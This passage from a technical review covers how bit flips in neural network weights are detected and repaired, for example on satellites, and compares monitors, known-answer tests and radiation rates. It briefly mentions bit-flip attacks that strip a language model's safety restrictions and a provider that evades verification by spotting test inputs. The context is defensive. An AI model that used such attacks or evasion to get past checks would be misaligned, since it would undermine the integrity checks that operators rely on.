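lower limit = minimum − e × (average − minimum)

upper limit = maximum + e × (maximum − average)

They normally use e = 0.3. If g ranged from 2 to 10 with an average of 5, the limits would be 1.1 and 11.5.

The check also detects damage to the program, which a weight checksum does not cover. Chen and colleagues flipped every instruction bit, one at a time, in 13 compiled networks. On average, 2.9% of the flips reduced the network to random guessing. Converting weights to INT8 did not remove the problem, since the instructions remain ordinary machine code. However, the code in one version of ResNet-50 takes up only 343,248 bits, compared with roughly 750 million for the FP32 weights, so only about one random flip in 2,000 would hit the code.

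A wrong instruction that changes the answer will often change g as well. BitShield strengthens this connection by computing a checksum of the program code during every inference. It stores some of the numbers needed for g in a masked form, combined by XOR with the correct code checksum c_0. To recover such a number W, the program applies XOR again with the current checksum c:

(W XOR c_0) XOR c = W only if c = c_0

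If any instruction bit has changed, the program recovers the wrong number and g will probably fall outside its limits. Before each layer, BitShield also compares the checksums directly and stops the program if they differ. This comparison is enough for nearly all accidental flips. The masking adds protection in case an attacker damages the comparison code.

Chen and colleagues simulated 7,500 attacks and counted an attack as successful if it cut accuracy by at least three percentage points without detection. Only 2.5% succeeded, which gives the paper's headline mitigation rate of 97.5%. However, only 63% of the attacks raised an alarm, and most of the others failed because the simulated attacker found no usable bits. Among the 2,500 attacks on weights, 89% raised an alarm and 7.5% succeeded. The protection increased inference time by 2.5% on average, and by 8.2% for the one network with 1,000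 classes.

### Classifiers that check the output

Another approach is to train a small classifier to recognise suspicious outputs. Reviriego, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe one in *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems*. It runs concurrently with the main network, reads the network's final scores, and learns from examples with and without a flipped bit. They want it to detect only errors that change the answer.

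Reviriego and colleagues tested the concurrent classifier on CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, and on BERT, a language model with 110 million weights. In one text task, BERT chooses among six emotions for a sentence, and the classifier reads the six scores. In another, BERT finds the answer to a question in a passage, and the classifier reads the scores for where the answer starts and ends. The researchers report that a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, detected more than 95% of errors. This result may not carry over to models that write their own text, because they produce new scores for every word or part of a word, while BERT selects from existing options in both tasks.

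*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) uses a small neural network for the same purpose. In its example, a damaged network classified a handwritten 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the score for 6 is normally the lowest of the ten, but here it was among the highest, and the overall pattern resembled that of a 5. The small network learns such patterns and raises an alarm when the scores do not fit the chosen class.

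Half of the supervising network's training examples are wrong answers caused by a flip. A quarter come from the undamaged network, and a quarter from damaged networks that still gave the right answer. An alarm over a harmless flip therefore counts as a mistake, unlike in BARE-AI. Across five image classifiers, the supervising network detected 91.5% to 95.4% of the wrong answers. It also raised an alarm for 2.6% to 12.0% of the right answers, a figure that combines false alarms with alarms over harmless flips. It adds 0.3% to 1.1% to the number of trained values.

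### What each monitor counts as a detection

The detection rates of these monitors are not directly comparable, because each paper counts something different.

| Monitor | What counts as success | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Range limits (Geissler and colleagues) | An alarm on an image whose answer a weight flip has made wrong | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| *BARE-AI* | A correct decision on whether the network contains any flipped bits | 74% to 98% |
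| BitShield (Chen and colleagues) | An attack that fails, whether or not it raises an alarm | 97.5% |
| Concurrent classifier (Reviriego and colleagues) | An alarm when a flip changes the answer | More than 95% |
| ESupNNet (Cano-Páez and colleagues) | An alarm when a flip makes the answer wrong | 91.5% to 95.4% |

None of these results directly measures coverage, the share of critical flips that a check detects. Range limits and output classifiers check each image separately, so they have repeated chances to detect the same flip. If a flip changes 3% of a network's answers, the monitor may miss the first wrong answer and detect a later one. Its eventual coverage can therefore be higher than its detection rate per image, but detection takes longer.

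### Why most alarms may be false

Test sets like those in *ESupNNet* contain as many damaging flips as good answers. But critical flips are rare in deployment, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose that a critical flip is in memory during one check in 10,000. The monitor detects the flip in 98% of those checks and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million checks, a critical flip is present during 100, which produce 98 genuine alarms. The other 999,900 produce 9,999 false alarms, so only 98 of the 10,097 alarms, or about 1%, are genuine.

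If p is the share of checks that meet a critical flip, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

genuine share of alarms = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

With d and p unchanged, the result depends heavily on f:

| False-alarm rate | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 49% |

Raising detection from 98% to 100% would barely change these shares. A false-alarm rate of 4%, similar to BARE-AI's for one random flip, would mean about 400 false alarms for every genuine one, so a satellite that stopped its classifier at every alarm would nearly always stop a healthy network.

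### What repeating the check changes

A flipped weight stays wrong until someone reloads it, so a genuine alarm should recur. Many false alarms will not. Suppose the operator acts only after several alarms in a row, and the results of successive checks are independent. For a million such series with the same rates as before:

| Alarms required in a row | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Genuine share |
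|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 96 | 100 | 49% |
| 3 | 94 | 1 | 99% |

The benefit depends on false alarms being independent. Rechecking the same image with the same weights normally gives the same result, so a false alarm recurs. The next image may not help much either if it shows a similar scene. If half of all false alarms recur on the second image, requiring two alarms raises the share of alarms that are genuine only to about 2%.

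Repeating the check after an alarm is much more informative if the weights are first reloaded from a golden copy. If the alarm disappears on the same image, damaged weights are the likely cause. If it recurs, the image or the monitor is the more likely cause. Cano-Páez and colleagues recommend reloading the weights and running the image again. A CRC over the weights can also show whether a stored bit has changed, without a second inference.

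Reviriego and colleagues repeat the inference after an alarm and ignore a second alarm, assuming that the network has misclassified the input. This works under their assumptions that the processor fetches fresh weights for each inference and that the flip affects only the fetched copy. If the flip is in main memory, the second run uses the same wrong weight, so the alarm recurs and is ignored even though the fault is real.

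Counting alarms over many different images is another option. With ResNet-50, ESupNNet raised an alarm for 3.8% of correct answers and 92.3% of answers that a flip had made wrong. If a critical flip made 3% of answers wrong, the alarm rate would rise to about 6.5%. In 1,000 images, there would be roughly 65 alarms instead of 38, while chance would normally move the count by about six. The higher count is much stronger evidence than a single alarm, but collecting it takes 1,000 images, and the comparison is valid only if the images have not become harder.

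### Unusual inputs that look like faults

A satellite's images can quickly become harder to classify. If the classifier was trained mostly on farmland and cities, an image of a lava field, thick smoke or sunlight reflected from water may move its activations away from their recorded values even though every bit is correct. Neighbouring images are likely to have the same effect, so several alarms in a row could all be false.

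The normal range depends on the images used to set it. For ResNet-50, Geissler and colleagues found upper limits as high as 45 with ordinary photographs, but only as high as 19 after they retrained the network on pictures from traffic cameras. Limits for a satellite should therefore come from images as varied as those it will take. An unfamiliar scene can cause a false alarm, and if the network also sets out-of-range activations to zero, it may erase genuine features of the image.

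Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on deliberately unsuitable inputs, such as handwritten digits given to a network trained on small colour photographs. They varied e, which sets how far BitShield widens its limits.

| Value of e | Alarms on unsuitable inputs, ResNet-50 | Alarms on unsuitable inputs, GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.93% | 6.16% |
| 0.3 | 1.32% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 0.27% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

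With e at 0.3 or above, normal test images caused no alarms. But at 1.0, the success rate of attacks on GoogLeNet's weights rose by eight percentage points, so wider limits can hide real damage. The results are encouraging, although digits and small photographs are poor substitutes for satellite images. If 5% of a satellite's 10,000 daily images were equally unsuitable, an alarm rate of 1.32% on those 500 images would give about seven false alarms a day.

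BARE-AI leaves the effect of harmless input changes to future work. It does test whether a classifier trained on one network and set of images works on others, and reports accuracies of 93.8% to 95.7%. The tests involve detecting flips in a different network, but they do not measure how often an undamaged network triggers an alarm on unfamiliar scenes.

ESupNNet's training and main tests use only images that the undamaged network classifies correctly, yet the undamaged ResNet-50 gets about 19% of its images wrong. The supervising network may flag some of these ordinary errors as damage, and unfamiliar scenes would probably produce more such errors. Such an alarm could still be useful as a warning not to trust the answer, but reloading the weights would not correct the answer.

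### Protecting the monitor's own memory

Bits can also flip in the limits, statistics and trained values that a monitor relies on. Suppose a monitor stores an upper limit of 20 in FP32. The top exponent bit of 20 is 1, so flipping it reduces the limit to nearly zero, and every ordinary positive activation exceeds it. If the program replaces out-of-range values with zero, this one flip sets the entire layer to zero. Flipping the next exponent bit instead raises the limit to about 3.7 × 10^20, which effectively disables the check without any sign of a fault.

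*BARE-AI* keeps its monitor's data, a few kilobytes, in on-chip memory that Rowhammer does not affect. Radiation can still flip bits there. At the rate Wang and colleagues estimate for commercial memory in low Earth orbit, 4 kilobytes would receive about one flip every 67 days.

Protecting so little data adds little overhead. *BARE-AI* proposes protecting the classifier's stored values with SECDED, which would take a few hundred bytes, and the counters with parity bits. Running three copies of the classifier and taking a majority vote would add less than 4% to the area of even the smallest AI chip in the study. The monitor could also periodically check its stored values against a hash in permanent on-chip memory and withhold the network's output if they don't match.

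## Test inputs with known answers

A satellite operator can rule out unfamiliar scenes as a cause of alarms by testing the network on images chosen in advance. Before launch, an engineer runs the undamaged network on these images and records its outputs as the known answers, even if it labels some images wrongly. In service, the satellite reruns the images at intervals and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. If the program does the same arithmetic in the same order each time, an undamaged network always gives the same output for the same image. An exact comparison then raises no false alarms as long as the test images and recorded answers are intact.

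### How much of the result to compare

The comparison can cover the numbers inside the network, all its output scores, or only its top answer. Suppose an undamaged network gives a test image a probability of 0.70 for cloud, 0.20 for snow and 0.10 for water. Three different flips could have these effects:

| Effect of the flip on the test image | Internal values | All output scores | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
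| A sum inside the network changes from −0.30 to −0.25, and ReLU turns both into 0 | Different | Same | Same |
| Cloud falls to 0.66 and snow rises to 0.24 | Different | Different | Same |
| Cloud falls to 0.40 and snow rises to 0.50 | Different | Different | Different |

Comparing internal values detects almost any change, much as an integrity check does. Comparing top answers ignores flips that leave the test answers unchanged. But the flip in the second row could still change the network's answer from cloud to snow on another image, where the two scores are closer.

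In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) measured how much the detection rate falls when results are compared more coarsely. They altered three image classifiers and ran one specially chosen test image through each. The table gives the share of trials in which the result differed from the recorded one.

| Change to the network | Top label | Top three labels | All probabilities, to one decimal place | All probabilities, to two decimal places |
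|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser retrained to respond to a hidden trigger | 94.1% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Traffic-sign classifier retrained to misread stop signs | 87.7% | 100% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Photograph classifier converted from 32-bit to 8-bit weights | 50.3% | 100% | 54.1% | 71.2% |

Rounded probabilities did worse than the top three labels in the traffic-sign test because most probabilities rounded to zero, which hid changes in their order. All three changes affect many weights at once, so a single flipped bit would usually be harder to detect.

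### LM-Fix

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses a known-answer test for language models. These models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and score how likely each token in their vocabulary is to come next.

After the model writes a reply, but before the user receives it, LM-Fix feeds the model a fixed test text and has it generate one more token. LM-Fix then compares the numbers the model produced just before choosing that token with a stored reference. If they match exactly, the user receives the reply. Otherwise, LM-Fix repairs the model and processes the prompt again.

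Tahmasivand and colleagues tested ten models with 500,000 random single-bit flips each. The ranges below cover all the models in each number format.

| Number format | Flips detected with 1 test token | With 200 tokens | With 1,000 tokens | Added run time with 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (2 models) | 46–48% | 93.7–96.6% | 98.0–98.9% | 4.7–7.7% |
| Float16 (3 models) | 24–36% | 91.1–95.1% | 97.7–98.8% | 1.0–2.4% |
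| Bfloat16 (2 models) | 14–19% | 91.4–93.6% | 96.8–98.1% | 3.4–4.0% |
| FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format (2 models) | 8–10% | 95.7–97.1% | 97.5–99.2% | 2.2–2.8% |
| INT8 (1 model) | 35% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |

With 200 tokens, the detection rate was below 94% for five of the ten models and above 98% only for the INT8 model. Yet the paper's abstract gives a rate of more than 94%, and a later passage gives over 98% for 200 tokens.

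Rounding probably explains many of the misses. If a flip shifts a result from 1.5 to 1.501, rounding to bfloat16 turns it back into exactly 1.5. A longer text multiplies each weight by more inputs, so the change is more likely to survive rounding in at least one result. INT8 may do best because flipping even the lowest bit changes a weight by a fairly large step.

A test input may not use every weight, and flips in unused weights go undetected. For example, a language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Unless the model also uses these rows to compute its output scores, processing a 200-token text uses at most 200 of them. Mixture-of-experts models have a similar gap because they send each token through only some of their weights.

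The test's run time is compared with the time taken to generate a reply of up to 200 tokens. A 20-token reply takes roughly a tenth as long, so the same test would add about ten times the percentage overhead. Running the test only every few minutes would reduce the overhead but delay detection, as with a periodic scan of the weights.

Tahmasivand and colleagues report that the detection reference takes less than 1 KB. This suggests that it is a short summary, such as a hash, because storing one float16 score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.2's vocabulary would take about 256 KB.

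After an alarm, LM-Fix clears the processor's cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and repeats the test. If the mismatch remains, it compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layer. The positions of the wrong outputs in that layer show which columns of its weight table contain damage. LM-Fix then rotates the table by 90 degrees and repeats the comparison to find the rows. The damaged weights are where these rows and columns cross.

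LM-Fix recovers the values of damaged weights by solving equations. Suppose a column contains the weights 12, 5 and 7, and the test inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The stored result is 1 × 12 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 43. If the 5 has become 13, subtracting the contributions of the two good weights from 43 leaves 10, and dividing by the input 2 gives the original 5. If several weights in one column are damaged, LM-Fix needs several equations with different inputs. It treats each weight's bits as a whole number for these calculations, so rounding cannot affect the answer.

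This method can restore up to 50 weights per layer, and Tahmasivand and colleagues report that it is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. The repair data takes 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, or about 110 to 300 MB for a 6 GB model. This data needs protection too, because an error in it could cause a wrong repair.

LM-Fix also detected and repaired every attack in a test of two published methods that remove a language model's safety restrictions by flipping 5 to 25 bits. Both methods predate LM-Fix, so the test does not cover attackers who take it into account.

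LM-Fix runs the model, but it works much like an integrity check. It detects more than 90% of random flips, most of which are probably harmless, so an alarm gives little indication of whether the flip is critical. A hash of the weights would detect nearly all the same flips, but LM-Fix can also detect errors in the cache and the arithmetic, which leave the stored weights unchanged.

### Are the undetected flips harmless?

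Tahmasivand and colleagues call the flips that LM-Fix misses "silent safe bit-flips". They conclude that operators can ignore these flips because most are in low-order bits and the flips did not meaningfully change the model's perplexity.

If a text has N tokens and the model gives the i-th token a probability P(x_i), then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(x_i))

This average is good for detecting broad damage. In the worst random-flip trials on OPT-125M, it rose into the thousands. But it can miss a serious error in one place. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 on a 10,000-token text, and a flip lowers the probability of one correct token, a digit in a medicine's dose, from 0.5 to 0.001. The model will now almost certainly get the dose wrong, but its perplexity rises only to 10.006.

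Gains and losses can also cancel in an average. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared text from the language model Llama 3.1 8B with text from a version whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits. After one setting was adjusted, both sets of text had the same average cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A detector based on that average did little better than chance, while a token-by-token comparison still distinguished the models. The experiment shows that two models can have the same average and still behave differently, but it is not evidence that LM-Fix's missed flips are harmful, because the averages were matched on purpose.

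Most of the missed flips are in low-order bits, which is stronger evidence because such a flip barely changes the weight. A flip in a high bit can also go undetected if the weight happens to be multiplied by zero on the test text, and that flip could then matter for another text. Perplexity and bit position together suggest that the missed flips rarely cause broad damage, but they do not establish that each one is harmless for every use.

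LM-Fix's detection rates count all flips, so the tests do not measure its coverage, which may be higher than 91%. In their plans for future work, Tahmasivand and colleagues acknowledge that some faults subtly change a model's content. They propose adding tasks with known answers and checks on whether the model's answers stay the same when a question is reworded.

### VerIDeep and inputs that react to small changes

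Ordinary images make poor test inputs if the network classifies them with high confidence, because small changes to its weights then leave the answers the same. VerIDeep alters images to make the network's outputs as sensitive to its weights as possible.

Let f(W, x) be the network's outputs for weights W and input x. If the weights change by a small amount Δw, each output changes by approximately

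f_i(W + Δw, x) − f_i(W, x) ≈ (∂f_i/∂W) · Δw

Nobody knows Δw in advance, so VerIDeep looks for an image v that makes the derivatives large:

v = argmax_x ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

subject to p ≤ x_j ≤ q for every pixel j, and ‖x − v_0‖ ≤ ε

The program maximises the sum of the squares of all the derivatives. The first condition keeps every pixel within the valid range, usually 0 to 255, and the second keeps the image close to an ordinary image v_0. The program starts from v_0 and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the sum.

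One image cannot test every weight. If a neuron (one of the units that make up a layer) outputs zero for an image, the weights that multiply its output have no effect, so their derivatives are zero. He et al. therefore generate 100 candidate images and build a small set from them, repeatedly adding the image that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In the face recogniser, ten images activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons they tracked. Those images could not reveal changes to the weights that multiply the outputs of the other 800 neurons.

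For the traffic-sign classifier that misread stop signs, comparing only the top labels of two selected images detected nearly every altered network, while two ordinary images detected 10.6%.

These results are less informative about random bit flips. He et al. maximised sensitivity only to the last layer's weights, because all the attacks they considered change that layer, while radiation can hit any layer. The approximation is also doubtful for a flipped top bit, as are the gradient estimates in SANAI and HASHTAG. To use such images to detect flips caused by radiation, an engineer would need to include the other layers and then measure detection with actual flips.

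### PublicCheck

VerIDeep needs access to the weights to calculate the derivatives. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) finds sensitive images using only the network's answers. It uses an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code.

PublicCheck takes an ordinary image with code z and looks for the smallest change Δz that makes the classifier give the image reconstructed from z + Δz a different label. That image lies on the boundary between two classes. PublicCheck then generates more images with changes of about that size and keeps those that still look natural. A small alteration to the network tends to move the boundary, which changes the labels of some of these images.

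The test compares only top labels. With five images, it detected every altered network in the main experiments, which covered three kinds of hidden-trigger attack and networks with 15% to 24% of their weights removed. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers with weights removed, one image detected 57% and two images detected 98%. The 98% is surprisingly high, because two independent tests that each detect 57% would together detect about 82%. Like the VerIDeep experiments, these changed many weights and did not measure detection of single flips.

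### One test image

Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, reduce the test to one image and one run of the network. They designed it for chips that store weights in memristors, components that hold a value as electrical resistance, and tested it only in simulation.

They adjust the test image until the undamaged network's output scores, taken together, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In service, the program calculates the current mean μ and standard deviation σ and combines them into one number:

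D = log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

D is zero if μ is still 0 and σ is still 1, and the program raises an alarm if D reaches a threshold t. For example, a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1.01 give a D of about 0.0003, which raises an alarm if t is 0.0001.

The program doesn't need to store the expected scores, since the target is always 0 and 1. But summarising the scores in two numbers means the check can miss some changes in behaviour. If a flip swapped the scores of the two highest classes, the top answer would change but D would stay the same. The method also needs about 20 or more classes to estimate μ and σ reliably.

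Ahmed and Tahoori simulated 1,000 damaged chips for each network and fault rate. With 0.1% of the weight bits flipped, the test detected every damaged chip. With 0.02% flipped, it detected 98.6% to 99.9% of the damaged image classifiers. In ResNet-18, the lower rate is about 18,700 flips, which would take more than a year to build up at the rate Wang, Qiu and colleagues estimate for commercial memory in low Earth orbit. The 100% coverage therefore doesn't show whether the test can detect a single flip.

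At the three lowest fault rates, lowering the threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ raised detection from 99.1–99.7% to 100%. A threshold that low works only if the undamaged network gives almost exactly the same scores every time.

### When an undamaged model gives different results

Some systems do not reproduce their results exactly, even with the same weights and input. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. In FP32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

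Servers often change this order because they process requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the processor divides up long sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch size as the largest cause of differing results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of graphics processors also affected the responses. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the differences persist even if the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt under that rule produced 80 different outputs.

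An exact test such as LM-Fix could raise false alarms in these conditions. One remedy is to use kernels (the small programs that carry out each step on a graphics processor) that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The operator also has to keep the hardware and software the same, and record new reference values from verified weights after every change. A satellite that runs one image at a time on one processor can often meet these requirements. INT8 arithmetic also helps, because whole-number sums do not depend on the order of addition unless they overflow.

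If exact results are impossible, the operator needs a tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues set one by running the correct model on trusted hardware in every configuration they consider acceptable. They score how far the result for each token is from a reference, then average the scores over many tokens. The test raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. If 99% of the averages from undamaged runs are below the threshold, the false-alarm rate is about 1%, so a test that runs every hour would raise a false alarm about once every four days.

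The choice of acceptable configurations affects what the test can detect. For one language model, accepting different types of graphics processor made it hard to detect a small change in a sampling setting. Another software implementation differed from the reference about as much as one of the deliberate faults, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the acceptable set.

Their results also confirm the advantage of comparing internal values. To detect that a model's weights had been reduced to 4 bits, the test needed about 300 tokens when it compared outputs, but only two when it compared activations. Each output token carried little information because over 98% of the tokens from a correct model matched the reference exactly, and a slightly altered model also produced mostly the same tokens.

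A tolerance hides any flip whose effect is smaller than normal rounding differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that the tolerance needed for bfloat16 could also leave room for deliberate, harmful changes to activations, and it recommends FP32 as the minimum precision for checking a model's results.

### Testing a model on someone else's computer

A customer who rents a model from a cloud provider usually cannot read the weights in the provider's memory. Asking for a hash does not help if the provider is dishonest, because it could send the hash of the correct file while running a different model. VerIDeep and PublicCheck address this situation, in which the customer can only send inputs and examine the answers.

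Both try to make their test images look ordinary, because a provider that recognised them could answer them with a saved copy of the original model and use an altered one for all other inputs. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that hiding test inputs this way is difficult. It proves that if changes to a model affect its answers to test inputs more than its answers to ordinary inputs, the two groups of inputs must also differ statistically.

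Hoque and colleagues tested five methods, including PublicCheck, on three types of network and three image collections. When the provider knew which method the customer was using, it could distinguish test images from ordinary ones almost perfectly. All five methods then needed more queries than a test with ordinary images, although they were designed to need fewer. The methods kept a small advantage in a few cases where the provider did not know which one was in use. Making the test images harder to recognise made them less sensitive or harder to generate.

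This problem does not arise with radiation, because it requires an attacker who recognises the test images and substitutes a good copy of the model. A satellite operator can therefore drop VerIDeep's requirement that test images stay close to ordinary ones, and use the most sensitive images available. The operator can usually read the weights too, so a hash can check the stored bits while the test images check the program and the processor.

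## Radiation upsets in orbit and the time between reloads

The rate at which radiation flips bits on a satellite affects how often a hash or a set of test images reveals damage. It also determines how long a network can run without a reload before its answers get noticeably worse.

### Flip rates at different heights

Wang and colleagues take their rate, about 4.76 × 10^(−7) flips per bit per day, from a three-year record of commercial memory chips on Jason-2, an ocean-monitoring satellite that orbited at 1,336 km. They cite a range of 10^(−7) to 10^(−6) for low Earth orbit in general. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, by Peter Ma and Joshua Bloom, uses the top of that range and cites a 2002 publication on SAC-C, a satellite in polar orbit. Neither paper reports how much shielding the chips had.

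The next table compares these rates with the ground-level rate that Yan and colleagues used and with Ma and Bloom's figure for airliners.

| Place | Flips per bit per day | Flips per day in 40 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Ground level | 1.1 × 10^(−10) | 0.04 |
| Airliner at 12 km | 1 × 10^(−9) | 0.3 |
| Jason-2, 1,336 km | 4.8 × 10^(−7) | 152 |
| Low Earth orbit, Ma and Bloom's figure | 1 × 10^(−6) | 320 |

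Most of the difference comes from the number of particles. The atmosphere stops nearly all of them before they reach the ground, and Earth's magnetic field deflects many before they reach a low orbit. The field is weakest over the South Atlantic, where trapped protons come closest to Earth. Wang and colleagues identify this region, the South Atlantic Anomaly, as the worst affected, and note that it is smaller at 657 km than at Jason-2's height. Many of a satellite's bit flips therefore occur during its short crossings of the region. Scrubbing means reading memory at intervals and correcting or reloading what has changed. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends adjusting the scrubbing rate to the risk in the satellite's orbit and to the faults measured on board.

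Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ma and Bloom give a rate for medium or geostationary orbit. The low-orbit figures do not apply there, because navigation satellites at about 20,000 km pass through a different part of the radiation belts, and geostationary satellites at about 36,000 km get much less magnetic protection from cosmic rays and solar storms. Operators of these satellites need to calculate or test the upset rate for their actual chip, orbit and shielding.

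### The figure of 16 million flips a day

Zheng and colleagues, who developed SAVE, state that one satellite may experience about 16 million bit flips a day, citing Wang and colleagues. In their account of radiation in orbit, Wang and colleagues write of hundreds of flips a day and do not give the 16 million figure. At Jason-2's rate, 16 million flips a day would require about 4.2 terabytes of exposed memory. The computer on the radar satellite Chaohu-1 has 8 GB, which would receive about 30,000 flips a day at the same rate.

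The number may be the product of two other figures in Wang and colleagues' paper. The paper mentions satellites that process 20 terabytes of data a day, or 1.6 × 10^14 bits. Multiplying this by 10^(−7), the low end of the paper's range, gives exactly 16 million. If the number was calculated this way, the calculation assumes that all the data collected in a day stays in memory for the whole day.

### Strikes that flip several bits

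SECDED can repair only one flip per word, so it cannot repair the damage when a single strike flips two neighbouring bits of the same word. Designers reduce this risk by interleaving memory, so that neighbouring cells belong to different words. Wang and colleagues describe a strike recorded in flight that changed the same bit at two addresses 512 apart. The two cells were next to each other on the chip but belonged to different words, so SECDED could have repaired both.

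Interleaving works only for small groups of flips. If neighbouring bits alternate among four words, a strike that flips four bits in a row puts one flip in each word, and SECDED repairs them all. A strike that flips five in a row puts two in one word, which SECDED can detect but not repair.

Estimates of how often this happens vary. Wang and colleagues draw on a neutron test of a 28-nanometre chip and let at most 15% of strikes flip more than one bit. Ma and Bloom assume 33%, based on simulations of 45- and 32-nanometre memory. In their model, a strike flips m neighbouring bits with probability

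P(m) ∝ m^(−2.2), for m from 1 to 256

Each strike flips 2.65 bits on average. About 9% of strikes flip five or more bits, but these strikes account for just over half of all flipped bits.

### AI chips in particle beams

A particle beam can reproduce years of radiation in hours. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes how Google tested its AI processor, the TPU, in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis, as part of Project Suncatcher, its plan to run AI computing on satellites. The beam covered both the processor and the stacked memory beside it. The memory errors Google observed were ones that the built-in ECC could not repair, and they halted the test. The memory reports repaired flips only above a threshold set by the manufacturer, so Google could not work out the ratio of repaired flips to unrepairable errors.

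*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives Google's estimate of the total dose behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium: about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over five years. Google considered this acceptable. At the beam's lowest setting, about 2 rad per minute, a chip absorbs a year's dose in 75 minutes. Total dose measures gradual wear, so it does not indicate how often weights will change.

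NASA (2024) ran an object detector on SAKURA-I, an AI chip made by EdgeCortix, in a 200 MeV proton beam. The beam caused no permanent damage. Some confidence scores changed, but the network still identified the objects correctly, and the errors seemed to disappear at the next inference. NASA suggests that the chip may have fetched fresh data from memory outside the beam. If so, the test is weak evidence about weights in orbit, where radiation also hits the main memory. Cox (2026), in *NASA Testing Confirms EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Radiation Resilience*, reports the company's claim, following a NASA heavy-ion test, that its next chip is suitable for low Earth orbit, geosynchronous orbit and the Moon.

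The 2026 neutron-beam test in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* exposed the weight memory itself to the beam. The chip ran a spiking network, in which neurons exchange brief pulses, to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy stayed stable at about 82% in runs of around 20 minutes. Six later runs lasted about four hours each with learning switched on, so the chip kept adjusting its weights. Accuracy suddenly collapsed in two of them.

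The measured flip rate implies that about 0.1% of the weight bits changed in each long run, which would take roughly three to six years at the low-orbit rates above. The researchers suspect that the collapses involved faults outside the weight memory, because their simulations of weight flips produced a more gradual decline. If they are right, a checksum over the weights would have missed the cause, but test images with known answers should have revealed the collapse. A checksum is also of little use on a chip that keeps learning, because learning also changes the weights, so the researchers had to count flips in runs with learning switched off.

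### RedNet

Wang and colleagues accept that flips will occur and alter the network so that fewer of them matter. Their design, RedNet, replaces ReLU with a function that grows slowly and has a cut-off:

LogClip(x) = log(x + 1) if 0 < x ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise

Each layer's θ comes from the largest values that layer produces on calibration images. If θ is 20, an input of 3 gives 1.39, an input of 15 gives 2.77 and an input of 1,000 gives 0. A large error therefore shrinks or disappears before it reaches the next layer.

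RedNet also adds small classifiers partway through the network. If one of them classifies an image with enough confidence, the network returns that result and skips the remaining layers, along with any damaged weights in them.

To test RedNet, Wang and colleagues built an emulator that flips bits in a running INT8 network according to the layout of the satellite's memory. With 500 flips, two of the four unprotected image classifiers lost more than 10% of their accuracy in over 20% of trials, and the other two did so in over 10% of trials. An object detector had losses of that size in 4.8% of trials. RedNet had no losses of that size in any of the five tasks. A 20 MB network, about the size of the object detector, would accumulate 500 flips in about a week at Jason-2's rate.

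Some of the paper's other results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that 100 flips reduced one classifier's accuracy by 48% to 96% when some strikes flipped several bits, by 31% to 56% when every strike flipped one bit, and by only about 1% when the flips fell at random without the emulator. The larger reductions cannot be typical, since even 500 flips caused a loss above 10% in only somewhat more than a tenth of the trials with that classifier. They may be worst cases, and among those, strikes that flip several bits appear to be more harmful.

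Skipping layers also made one classifier 8.4% faster on a copy of Chaohu-1's computer, with no loss of accuracy. Its speed rose from 95.8 to 103.9 megabits per second, just enough to keep up with the satellite's images, which arrive at 100 or more. But RedNet requires the operator to retrain the network, and it doesn't report or repair flips, so they continue to build up without anyone knowing how many there are.

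### Projection Healing

Cutting off large activations is less suitable for regression networks, which predict a quantity instead of a class, because the size of each activation affects the answer. Ma and Bloom designed Projection Healing for such networks. They train the network so that the weights in each row of a layer's table follow a smooth pattern. A flipped top bit then breaks the pattern, and the program can estimate the original weight from the others in the row.

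The smooth pattern is a combination of up to 32 fixed cosine waves. Let the row t hold N weights and let the columns of B hold the waves. The program first finds the combination closest to the row, then scores how far each weight is from it:

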